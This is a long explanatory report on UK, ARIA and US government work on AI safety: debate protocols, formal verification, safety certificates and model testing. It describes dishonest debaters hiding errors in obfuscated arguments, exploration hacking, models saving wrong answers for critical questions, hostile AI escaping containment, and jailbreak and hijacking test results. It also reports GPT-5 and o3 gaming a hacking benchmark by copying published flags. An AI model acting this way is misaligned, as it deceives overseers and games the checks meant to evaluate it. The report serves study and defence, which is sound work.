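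Weather forecasting gives a simple example. Suppose it rains on a fraction p of days like today, and a model announces a probability q. The trainer gives the model a penalty of (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. The average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The model cannot change p(1 − p), so the penalty is smallest when q = p. If training reaches that minimum, the model outputs the true probability. If training stops early, with the average penalty 0.01 above the minimum, then (q − p)² = 0.01 and the forecast is off by 0.1. For example, the model might output 60% when the true probability is 70%.

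Someone still has to check by experiment whether a particular training run got near the minimum. This is easy when the model forecasts the weather, because the trainer can compare its forecasts with the actual weather.

The alignment team wants a similar theorem about honesty. It chose honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and because people could ask an honest system whether a proposed action would do damage. The theorem would have to cover questions that people can't check for themselves or settle by waiting, as they could with a weather forecast. One example is whether a huge program written by an AI contains a hidden flaw.

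### Debate between AI systems

Debate is the team's main proposal for training AI systems on questions like these. Geoffrey Irving, who later became the institute's chief scientist, proposed it with colleagues in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The method works only if giving the correct answer is the best way to win.

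Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a million-step calculation, and the judge has time to check only one step. The judge asks both for the intermediate result at step 500,000. If their answers differ, the judge searches the first half for the dispute, and if they match, the second half. Each round halves the number of steps left to search. After 20 rounds the debaters disagree about a single step, which the judge can check, so a debater that gives the correct result every time will always win.

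The honest debater wins here because it can work out every intermediate result. A dishonest debater can avoid losing by building an argument so complicated that neither side knows where the mistake is. Suppose its answer depends on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and so on for five levels. There are 100,000 claims at the bottom, and only one is false. The honest debater may be sure the answer is wrong, but at each level it has to guess which of ten claims to attack, so it will reach the false one only about once in 100,000 debates.

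Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In a 2023 result that the agenda cites, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a dishonest debater can produce such an argument in polynomial time, which is fast enough to be practical, while an honest one may need exponential time to refute it. The alignment team wrote that experiments had helped to expose the problem and that, because of it, theory predicts debate will not converge to even approximate honesty.

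The team proposes prover-estimator debate as a solution. One system, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability. Suppose an answer depends on 100 independent claims and the estimator gives each a 99% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is then only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so the estimator can cast doubt on a complicated argument and no longer has to find the false claim in it. To defend its answer, the prover has to dispute the estimator's probability for one of the claims, and the debate continues from that claim.

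The new protocol needs its own assumption, called stability, that small errors in the estimates don't change the verdict. The 100-claim argument breaks this assumption, because if the estimator raises each probability from 99% to 99.9%, the chance that the whole answer is right rises from 37% to 90%. The team expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. It hopes to weaken the assumption, perhaps by using the fact that accidental mistakes usually do less damage than deliberate ones. When Brown-Cohen, Irving and a third author published the protocol in June 2025, it still had a stability assumption.

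### What the theorem leaves to experiment

Even a perfect theorem about debate would support only part of a safety case. The team's sketch has four main claims:

- The debate game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well.
- Training has taught the systems to play it well.
- The systems will behave in much the same way once they are in use.
- Giving correct answers most of the time is safe enough.

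The theorem is about the rules of the game, so it can support the claim that the game rewards correct answers, but it can't show that training worked. A model might avoid certain moves during training so that they are never rewarded, which researchers call exploration hacking. Existing theory doesn't rule this out. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and according to the alignment team, learning theory guarantees near-perfect training only for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest point.

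The team suggests an experiment instead. If a debate has reached equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its strategy, so researchers can freeze one debater, keep training the other to beat it, and watch the scores. If the frozen debater starts losing, it wasn't playing as well as it could have. If it keeps its score, that is evidence that the debate has reached equilibrium, though the extra training may have missed a winning strategy.

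A guarantee of correct answers "most of the time" is also weaker than it sounds. Theorems of this kind usually guarantee correct answers at a rate of 1 − ε, where ε is small, and assume that failures are random. A capable and dishonest system could save its wrong answers for the questions that matter most. Users could average many answers so that no single one is decisive, but the team doesn't think this is enough when one dishonest answer could be disastrous.

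The human judges are another weak point, because a clever debater can predict some of their mistakes. The team proposes assuming that judges are wrong on some unknown fraction of questions, and designing a debate that ends in "uncertain" whenever those mistakes could change the answer.

The specification is also a problem. The team wants honest systems, but its theorems are about correct answers, and an honest system can be mistaken. The team lists defining honesty precisely enough for a theorem as an open problem.

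None of this mathematics formally verifies a model. An asymptotic guarantee applies to an idealised game rather than the weights of a particular network, so people have to argue separately that a real model resembles the game's ideal player. Writing the theorem in Lean would rule out mistakes in the mathematics, but it wouldn't show that resemblance. The agenda likewise distinguishes asymptotic guarantees from methods that need "a formal proof that an AI system obeys some specification".

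### The Alignment Project

The alignment team planned from the start to pay outsiders to solve many of these problems. It thought there were already enough well-defined questions for about ten times as many theorists as then worked on alignment. Its funding call, the Alignment Project, opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million. On 20 February 2026, the government announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the total had passed £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

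The call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The £27 million total averages about £450,000 per project.

Much of the support comes from outside the British government. The partners include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. ARIA, which separately funds formal verification, is also a partner.

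The institute's announcement doesn't show how much of the total went to theory, experiments or formal methods, but the call did invite theory. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists the topics roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. In ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project*, a listing for grant applicants, the topics begin with information theory and cryptography, complexity theory, economic and game theory, and probabilistic methods. On a UK AISI page about the fund, two of the project's expert advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise its pursuit of "provable guarantees".

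Some of the grants fund mathematical work. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Ben Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi, also at Stanford, leads a study of what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems.

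A grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford funds research on convergence. Today's training methods can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will settle on. The team is testing a method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and steer.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, received a grant for a system it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. UK AISI describes this as a "prover-verifier style setup", but the components communicate in ordinary language, so the checker does not work like a proof assistant.

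Most of these five projects have a large theoretical element, and none is described as an attempt to verify a model or software. The institute and Stanford chose them for their own announcements, so they are a poor guide to the other 55. A reasonable guess is that theory received a substantial share and formal verification a small one.

In February 2026, UK AISI expected to open a second round that summer. It later said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but expected to offer other academic grants. It also set up a Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000. UK AISI gives cyber-attacks and AI misuse as examples of the fund's subjects, so the fund is closer to the empirical side of the agenda.

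### Departures and new money in 2026

In 2026, Irving and several colleagues left the institute to found Resolution, originally called Sequent, a non-profit research organisation based mainly in Berkeley, California. Its founding post lists Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the alignment team as founders alongside Irving, and says more researchers from the team were joining them. It doesn't say when they left. The other founders came from Timaeus, a group that studies alignment using singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn.

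Resolution has taken the alignment team's approach with it. The founders want principled reasons to expect that a system that behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can test it. They plan to prove asymptotic guarantees under stated assumptions about training, and to make real training match those assumptions as closely as they can. They don't aim to prove such guarantees for neural networks. They also expect their theories and proofs to be "toy" versions of reality, so even a formal proof would leave some doubt, which another experiment could reduce.

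They intend to automate much of the research and argue that theory makes this easier because a proof can filter out bad ideas: "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But they also suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and AI systems are not yet as good as the best human researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving. Choosing good specifications poses the same difficulty in software verification.

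The founders hope to raise $100–150 million at first, roughly three to four times the size of the Alignment Project, and to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. If they succeed, the main centre for this kind of theory will be a private non-profit in California, and the British government will have paid for its early development. UK AISI has lost its chief scientist and at least two members of the only team whose published methods included proof.

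On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute, more than four times the total for the Alignment Project. The money is for testing new AI systems, research, and developing technical standards. The announcement gives no spending period, so the annual increase is unclear. Its description of the funding doesn't mention proof. "Research" could include theory, but the only specific activities listed are testing and developing standards.

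Other official statements from 2026 emphasise testing. In June, UK AISI released a benchmark that measures whether AI systems admit to being AI when users ask, along with some of its evaluation software. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. It also promised support for "AI verification", in the broad sense of checking claims about how an AI system was developed, tested and assessed.

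### The four marks of weight

The agenda mentions formal proof only as an approach that the alignment team contrasts with its own. It describes no programme for verifying neural networks, software or hardware, though the institute's unpublished work could include one.

The institute has employed people who know formal methods. Irving once co-led a Google Brain project on theorem proving with neural networks, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. In August 2025, a message in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) invited people who work on Lean or other kinds of verification to the institute's alignment conference. However, the alignment team's published work was on the theory of training, and it is unclear how many of its theorists remain.

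The institute has contributed most through funding. Its Alignment Project has paid for mathematical research on a scale that few public bodies have matched in AI alignment. It is not known how much of the money went to formal methods, and the institute has no plans to repeat the programme in 2026.

UK AISI can't require developers to submit proofs. It would probably accept one as evidence, though, because its alignment team expected asymptotic guarantees to be part of a safety case, alongside evaluations of a model's behaviour and studies of its internal workings. In May 2025 the team wrote that it was still far from being able to build such a case.

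## Why does a separate British agency fund formal verification?

The UK AI Security Institute advises the government on models that exist now or soon will, so it needs methods that already work. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) can fund ideas that may take a decade to produce results or may fail completely. Formal methods are the main subject of its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which has more than twice the budget of the Alignment Project.

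The 2022 Act of Parliament that created ARIA allows it to favour research with a high risk of failure if the possible benefits are large. A director designs each programme and chooses its projects. The first director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, lead author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, who had written an early version of the plan in 2022. Britain's spending on formal verification for AI may therefore be due more to ARIA's choice of director than to any national preference for proof.

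*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, describes ARIA and UK AISI as complementary. UK AISI does technical work that directly informs policy, while ARIA funds fundamental research that could open up new options in 3 to 10 years. Dalrymple didn't want to rely on tests because they cover a limited range of prompts, and because users can build a released model into larger programs that call it repeatedly, which creates conditions that no evaluator tried. He wanted a guarantee that covered an infinite range of starting conditions. He wrote that very few researchers were working on one because most people thought it was impossible or would take too long to be worthwhile.

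### The 2024 gatekeeper

Dalrymple's first design centred on a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system act only if its output came with a proof that the risk stays below an agreed limit. The proof would apply to a mathematical model of the part of the world that the system affects.

Suppose an AI system runs a hospital's backup battery and earns money by selling spare power to the grid. The hospital sets a limit of 0.01% on the chance that the battery runs flat in the next 24 hours. The system proposes a schedule with a proof that, according to the model, the chance of running flat is at most one in a million in each hour. The chance of at least one failure can't be more than the sum of the hourly chances, which is at most 24 in a million, or 0.0024%. This is below the hospital's limit, so the gatekeeper lets the schedule through.

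For a less cautious schedule, the AI system might prove only that the risk in each hour is at most one in 100,000. Over 24 hours, these bounds add up to 0.024%, which is above the limit, so the gatekeeper rejects the schedule and a more cautious backup controller takes over. The true risk could still be below the limit, because the sum is only an upper bound, but the gatekeeper uses the bound that the AI system can prove.

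Dalrymple planned to adapt frontier models to help experts write the world model and the specifications, to search for proofs, and to train controllers that are easy to verify. A formally verified proof checker would check the results, but people would still have to audit the world model. Yoshua Bengio, who later founded LawZero, joined the programme as its scientific director, according to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director*.

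A specification could also compare the effects of the AI system's actions with what would happen if it did nothing. For example, it could limit the chance that the system injures somebody who would otherwise have been unharmed. The system would then not be responsible for every power cut that a storm causes. But the world model would have to predict what would happen both with and without the system's actions.

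The plan was to demonstrate all this in at least one practical area, such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains or running clinical trials. Dalrymple looked for problems that scientists already understand and can measure, but that have too many interacting parts for people to manage well. These criteria exclude the effects of a new virus on the human body, which is one of the main examples used by critics of guaranteed safe AI.

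He also hoped that a successful demonstration would lead to an international agreement that countries and companies would use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, at least until the most dangerous period was over. In his simplified game-theoretic model, whether they agree depends on how long the safe route takes and how much money it earns in the meantime. He estimated that in 2024 people thought it would take about 30 years of research and earn about 3% of the profits of unrestricted AI. Nobody in the model wants to cooperate on those terms. If the programme persuaded people that the safe route would take 13 years and earn 6%, cooperation would become rational for each side as long as the others cooperated too.

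### The change of course

The largest planned award was £18 million for a single non-profit organisation to do the machine-learning work. ARIA cancelled it in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the organisation would have developed would soon arrive anyway, and that he would probably select no winner. When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

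ARIA then narrowed the programme's applications. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams had won funding to develop safety guarantees for AI in critical settings. According to the programme's home page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency let these teams finish the first phase of the applications work but dropped the second, which would have covered physical systems, and moved its focus to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser.

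Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, gives two reasons for the new direction:

- Frontier AI had progressed faster than the programme's designers expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million from machine learning to tools that AI systems could use.
- A timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so ARIA decided to concentrate on making society more resilient.

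The new thesis also renumbered the technical areas (TAs), so "TA2" means machine learning in documents from 2024 and applications in documents from May 2026.

| 2024 thesis | May 2026 thesis | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| TA1 Scaffolding | TA1 Tooling | Modelling languages, proof checking, ways for people to review the work |
| TA2 Machine Learning | Cancelled | Adapting frontier models to write world models, find proofs and train verifiable controllers |
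| TA3 Applications | TA2 Applications | Demonstrations, initially in cybersecurity |

The first reason has held up well. The proofs about 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic published in October 2026 came from Claude, a general-purpose model, not from a system built for ARIA's workflow. But the same result raises the question of whether ARIA still needs to fund such proofs, since it is supposed to fund work that is unlikely to happen without it, and companies are now proving facts about software on a very large scale at their own expense. ARIA's money probably makes the most difference on work that companies have less incentive to do, such as writing specifications for water systems or building models of power grids.

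Dalrymple has stated the second reason more bluntly than the thesis does. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that an agreement to slow down was no longer politically feasible. He blamed China's effort to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. He argued that even if the effort fails, China's leaders have good enough reason to expect success that they won't agree to slow down. However, he thinks the US and China could agree to keep the most capable models away from the general public.

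ARIA had also assumed that developers might not openly release high-risk AI models, but it now considers that assumption false. This weakens the case for a gatekeeper, because anyone who finds the gatekeeper inconvenient can use an open model without one.

### Modelling languages

Before anyone can prove something about a power grid, they have to describe it mathematically. Each field already has its own language for such descriptions. An electrical engineer might describe the grid with differential equations, while an epidemiologist describes an outbreak as people moving at random between healthy and infected. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, so a proof about the grid during an epidemic would have to combine the two models.

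ARIA is paying researchers to develop a common language that can represent and combine all of these models. Most of the researchers use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases. The language must also express two kinds of uncertainty, because some risks have known probabilities and others do not.

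A shared language doesn't make a model accurate. The interviewer on the podcast objected that a world model only moves the uncertainty from the AI system to the model. Dalrymple answered that successful scientific theories tend to be simple, and that people already understand physics well enough at the scale of infrastructure. He also said the model doesn't need to predict everything. For instance, it couldn't forecast the weather 15 years ahead, but it might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. His answer is reasonable for a grid but less convincing for systems that depend on how people behave.

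### Certificates that are hard to find and easy to check

A certificate is evidence that a system meets its specification, in a form that a simple program can check. The standard example in control engineering is the Lyapunov function, which shows that a system will settle into a stable state.

Suppose a controller has to hold a power grid at its target frequency. Let x be the error in the frequency and y the error in a generator's output, both in suitable units. Every second, they change as follows:

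new x = 0.5x + y

new y = 0.5y

If the grid starts with x = 0 and y = 1, the frequency error jumps to 1, stays there for another second, and then begins to fall.

A Lyapunov function is a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. An obvious candidate is x² + y², but from x = 0 and y = 1 it rises from 1 to 1.25. A better choice is V = x² + 4y². Over one second it falls by

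0.75x² − xy + 2y² = (0.5x − y)² + 0.5x² + y².

Squares are never negative, so the fall is at least 0.5x² + y², which is at least a quarter of V. So V loses at least a quarter of its value every second, and both errors shrink towards zero from any starting point.

The number 4 is harder to find than to check, since checking it takes one line of algebra. That difference is much larger for a real grid with thousands of variables, controlled by a neural network. Nobody could write a Lyapunov function for such a system by hand, so Ammann proposes training a second neural network to act as one. If a candidate function fails, the checker returns a counterexample, like x = 0 and y = 1 above, which the AI system uses in its next attempt.

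A network used in this way still has to be small, because checking that its output falls whatever state the system starts from is a neural network verification problem, with the same exponential growth that limits the tools in VNN-COMP. Like the proof about the water tank, the certificate holds only while the equations describe the real system.

### What people still have to review

Ammann wants the toolkit to help people review specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. She hopes a small team could then supervise a much larger number of AI agents.

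The toolkit should also monitor systems while they run and raise an alarm when observations don't fit the world model. In the earlier water tank example, a monitor could detect that a blocked drain had stopped the level from falling. Depending on how full the tank was, the alarm might come too late to prevent the overflow.

Some choices in a specification are political. In the battery example, someone has to decide whether a 0.01% chance of failure is acceptable, and the patients may disagree with the people who profit from selling the power. Part of the programme therefore funds social scientists to study how the people affected should settle such limits.

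### The £20 million cybersecurity call

In May 2026, ARIA invited teams to build software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that attackers have an advantage today because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close every one. But software reachable over a network can do only what its code allows. If a team can specify what the software should do and prove that it never does anything else, attackers have no faulty behaviour to exploit.

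AI has made this more urgent. According to the call, a Claude model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Developers can use the same models to find and fix flaws first. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann supports this but says it won't be enough. Better bug-finding helps attackers and defenders about equally, she writes, and defenders then need time to install each fix. A proof can rule out a whole class of bugs at once.

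ARIA's call can fund three to six "blue teams", with roughly £2.5–3.5 million each. The teams must build components that are good enough for real use and have a realistic route to adoption. Suitable targets include network gateways, operating systems, the software that runs AI models, and proof checkers themselves. Every team must state which attacks it is defending against and the assumptions behind its proof. The teams keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs for others to inspect. AI must be central to the work, and ARIA will not fund tools on their own or vague claims of security.

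One suggested project is a verified control system for networks that use WireGuard, a protocol for encrypted connections. The control system decides which devices can find and reach each other. If an employee leaves and the company cancels their laptop's access, the laptop may still be able to connect to a machine that has the old settings. This is the same kind of fault as the old approval in the email agent example. A proof would have to show that only authorised devices can connect, including after the company adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. It would assume that WireGuard's encryption works and that each device's identity is genuine.

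A separate red team, with a budget of £2–3 million, will look for weaknesses that the proofs don't cover. The work runs in eight-week cycles. A blue team builds and verifies a component for six weeks while the red team watches. The red team then has a week to break it and report any successful attack in enough detail for others to reproduce it. In the last week, the blue team reviews the report and chooses a new target with ARIA.

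This is a good use of red teaming because the proof covers every input within the specification, so the red team can concentrate on threats the specification omits and assumptions that are false. But the red team has only one week and has to attack several components at once.

The call cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications to show that the aim is realistic. General-purpose models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of the tasks in the Dafny language, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. Those figures were already old when the call opened, and Anthropic's work on compiled libraries has since gone much further. ARIA expected this kind of progress, so it asks teams to choose a new target every eight weeks.

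ARIA planned to notify the first winners by the end of July 2026 and to start work on 1 September. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised a later round with a deadline of 31 October. As of 3 December, the programme's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, said that ARIA would announce the successful teams in the coming months. Keystone, the ARIA-funded project to build verified software for running language models, matches one of the call's targets, but it is unclear whether this call funds it. No red-team results are public.

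### Projects and early results

Most of the work so far has been theoretical. ARIA (2024) announced a first funding call of £3.5 million for TA1, and by June 2026 ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed 22 theory projects, mostly at universities.

One of the projects, at Topos Research UK, aims to give experts and software a common framework for modelling the world around an AI system. David Jaz Myers leads it, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In April 2026, he and Matteo Capucci, who leads another of the projects, published a paper on combining Lyapunov functions by "assume-guarantee" reasoning. In this method, the proof about each part of a system relies on assumptions about its neighbours, and the proofs about those neighbours establish the assumptions. For example, a proof about a power station might rely on demand never jumping by more than a certain amount, and a proof about the batteries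 on the grid might guarantee this. Engineers could then verify a large grid in pieces, without needing a single certificate for the whole grid.

Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads a project on certificates for systems that involve chance. These certificates use a quantity that falls on average, though it sometimes rises by chance, and they can put a limit on the probability of failure. In 2021, Giacobbe and Alessandro Abate of Oxford, who leads another project, published a method for training neural networks as Lyapunov functions, so ARIA was backing research that had already shown some promise.

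The theorists' main joint product, a dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages, is due in September 2026 and does not appear to be out yet. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, a blog post by a former teacher of two of the researchers, reports that ARIA separated all but a few teams from the main project and let them pursue their own interests. ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of the 22 as closed in September. The software is at an earlier stage. Dalrymple said that Kolm, a shared database that checks proofs as many AI agents build them, was very early but already on GitHub. He expects the first useful tools for modelling physical systems at the end of 2027, when the programme finishes.

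The best-documented application is SAILS, a project on medicine supply chains led by the start-up HASH. According to ARIA, the SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models, and identified the most promising uses for AI with safety guarantees. The team is now working with companies to build and test systems. This is useful preparation, but ARIA reports no deployed system and no measured improvement in the supply of medicines.

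### Safer AI, or AI that makes other things safer?

The programme now mainly uses AI to make other systems safe. For example, a blue team might ask an AI system to write a network gateway and prove it correct. The proof would apply to the gateway and would not change how trustworthy the AI system is.

The 2024 design was closer to making AI safe, but the gatekeeper would have controlled only what an AI system could do in one setting, such as a power grid. The same model could still have been dangerous elsewhere. On the podcast, Dalrymple said the idea was never to prove an AI system safe. He compared unsafe AI to uranium, which people can use if they keep it in a well-engineered container. The AI system works inside the container, and people take out only the products that come with a proof.

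A hostile AI system might still hide something harmful in a product that passes its checks. Dalrymple proposes adding criteria to the specification until only one solution meets them all, so that the system has no choice about what to hand over. He estimates that 5–12% of the economy consists of tasks that can be specified this tightly. That would be a lot of valuable work, but it leaves out most of what people want from AI.

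Verified software can also protect people from AI. It could stop a model from escaping its container, or make a water company harder for an AI system to attack. But the protection is partial. ARIA excludes deception of staff, supply-chain attacks and badly configured systems from the call, and it estimates that the attacks still covered account for 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime.

The new plan depends more on other people's success in aligning AI. Dalrymple now expects some AI systems to go rogue. He wants the trustworthy ones to use ARIA's tools to prove things to each other and cooperate against the rest, which only works if enough systems are trustworthy. One of Ammann's open questions is whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030. The answer matters most where people want AI to help write specifications, because a proof checker can't catch a dishonest specification.

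### The four marks of weight

ARIA names formal methods as the centre of Safeguarded AI, and both versions of the thesis are plans for extending them.

ARIA employs only a small core team to work on formal methods, and the programme's researchers work at universities and companies. But ARIA's leadership knows the subject. Kathleen Fisher, who became chief executive after the decision to cancel the machine-learning award, once led HACMS, a US military research programme on verified software.

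ARIA gives formal methods more weight in its funding than anywhere else. The £59 million includes the £20 million call, and Ammann wrote in May 2026 that ARIA had already committed all the money for the tools. Physical applications may get little of what remains, because the cybersecurity projects run until November 2027 and the programme ends a month later. Ammann has left open whether to hold another call in 2027.

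ARIA also requires proofs, but only from the blue teams it pays. It has no power to demand one from an AI company.

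## Who in the US government tests AI models, and who funds proofs?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. Its published mandate doesn't mention formal methods, though its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has recommended them for ordinary software. Funding for proofs comes from research agencies, mainly the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which once used formal methods to build a helicopter that hackers failed to take over.

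### CAISI's job and its troubles

NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute there, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Nearly all of the centre's published work carries an earlier name.

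NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a mandate that is mostly about evaluation. The centre signs voluntary agreements with AI companies and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Testing suits this focus because one successful attack is enough to demonstrate a risk. The centre also compares American models with foreign ones, checks the foreign models for backdoors, and helps to write voluntary guidelines.

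NIST (2026) listed CAISI's five focus areas in a March presentation. The two security areas are deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. The other three are encouraging the use of AI in the US economy, promoting American AI abroad, and tracking competition with China. The presentation mentions verification only in the broad sense used in TEVV, the testing term from the institute's early plans.

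CAISI has good access to models for a body without legal powers. Its agreements let it examine some companies' models before release. The agreements also waive the terms of service that would otherwise forbid its staff to attack those models. CAISI also chairs a task force that shares test results among agencies including the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Two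 former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had since asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

Some testing policy now comes from the White House. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after rogue AI agents breached several companies. It had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders therefore know less about American testing than they did a year earlier, and CAISI's older reports are the best guide to its methods.

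### The DeepSeek evaluation

The best known of these reports compares American models with those of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its models. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI published the comparison on 30 September 2025.

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and 13 of them measured performance. Some of the 19 were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that the evaluators ran the models on their own computers, so the results describe the models without any filters that DeepSeek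 adds to its online service.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main findings, and Ticong adds scores for individual benchmarks.

| Measure | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles solved (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Software bugs fixed (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 63–67% |
| Malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
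| Attempts to leak login codes after a hijacking attack | 37% (R1) | 4% |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests it was trained to refuse. In a hijacking attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for its user. CAISI tested hijacking in a simulated environment, where hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on passwords. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on leading American models.

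CAISI also found that GPT-5-mini performed about as well as DeepSeek's best model and cost 35% less on average. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025.

The security gaps are too large to blame on chance. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, took the results to mean that "American AI dominates", and the evaluation supports that as a ranking. But it doesn't show that the American models are secure. If a model answers 8% of malicious requests after a jailbreak, and the results are independent, someone who makes ten such requests has a 57% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). The jailbreak was also a common one, and a determined attacker would try others.

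Proof could not have produced most of these results, because there is no usable specification for fixing bugs well or avoiding propaganda. Hijacking is a partial exception. An engineer can't prove that a model will ignore planted instructions, but could prove that the software around the model never sends a password to an outside address, whatever the model outputs.

### What CAISI has found wrong with tests

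CAISI has been frank about the weaknesses of its main method. NIST reported that CAISI found models cheating when it reviewed its own records. In Cybench, a model has to break into a practice system and submit a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as evidence of success. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 instead searched the internet for a published solution and submitted the flag from there, and one in which OpenAI's o3 did the same. The scoring rule checked only whether the flag was right, so it counted these as successes, just as a specification that requires only sorted output would accept a sorting program that returns an empty list.

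A public benchmark can also mislead because models may have seen its answers in training. In 2026, NIST published an evaluation of a later model, DeepSeek V4, that included two benchmarks whose tasks are private. On the public SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%. These two tests contain different tasks, so exposure to answers in training may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, an agency that relied only on the public test would have seen a gap of 7 points instead of 34.

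Fixed security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are against attackers who adapt, so CAISI built a system that generates its own attacks. It starts with a set of hijacking attempts, measures how well each one works, keeps the best, and makes altered copies of them for the next round. The more rounds it needs to hijack a model, the harder that model is to exploit.

CAISI was similarly cautious in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026. Publicly available attacks never hijacked the model, but NIST concluded only that it was "probably more robust" than other models with downloadable weights.

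### What CAISI asked about AI agents

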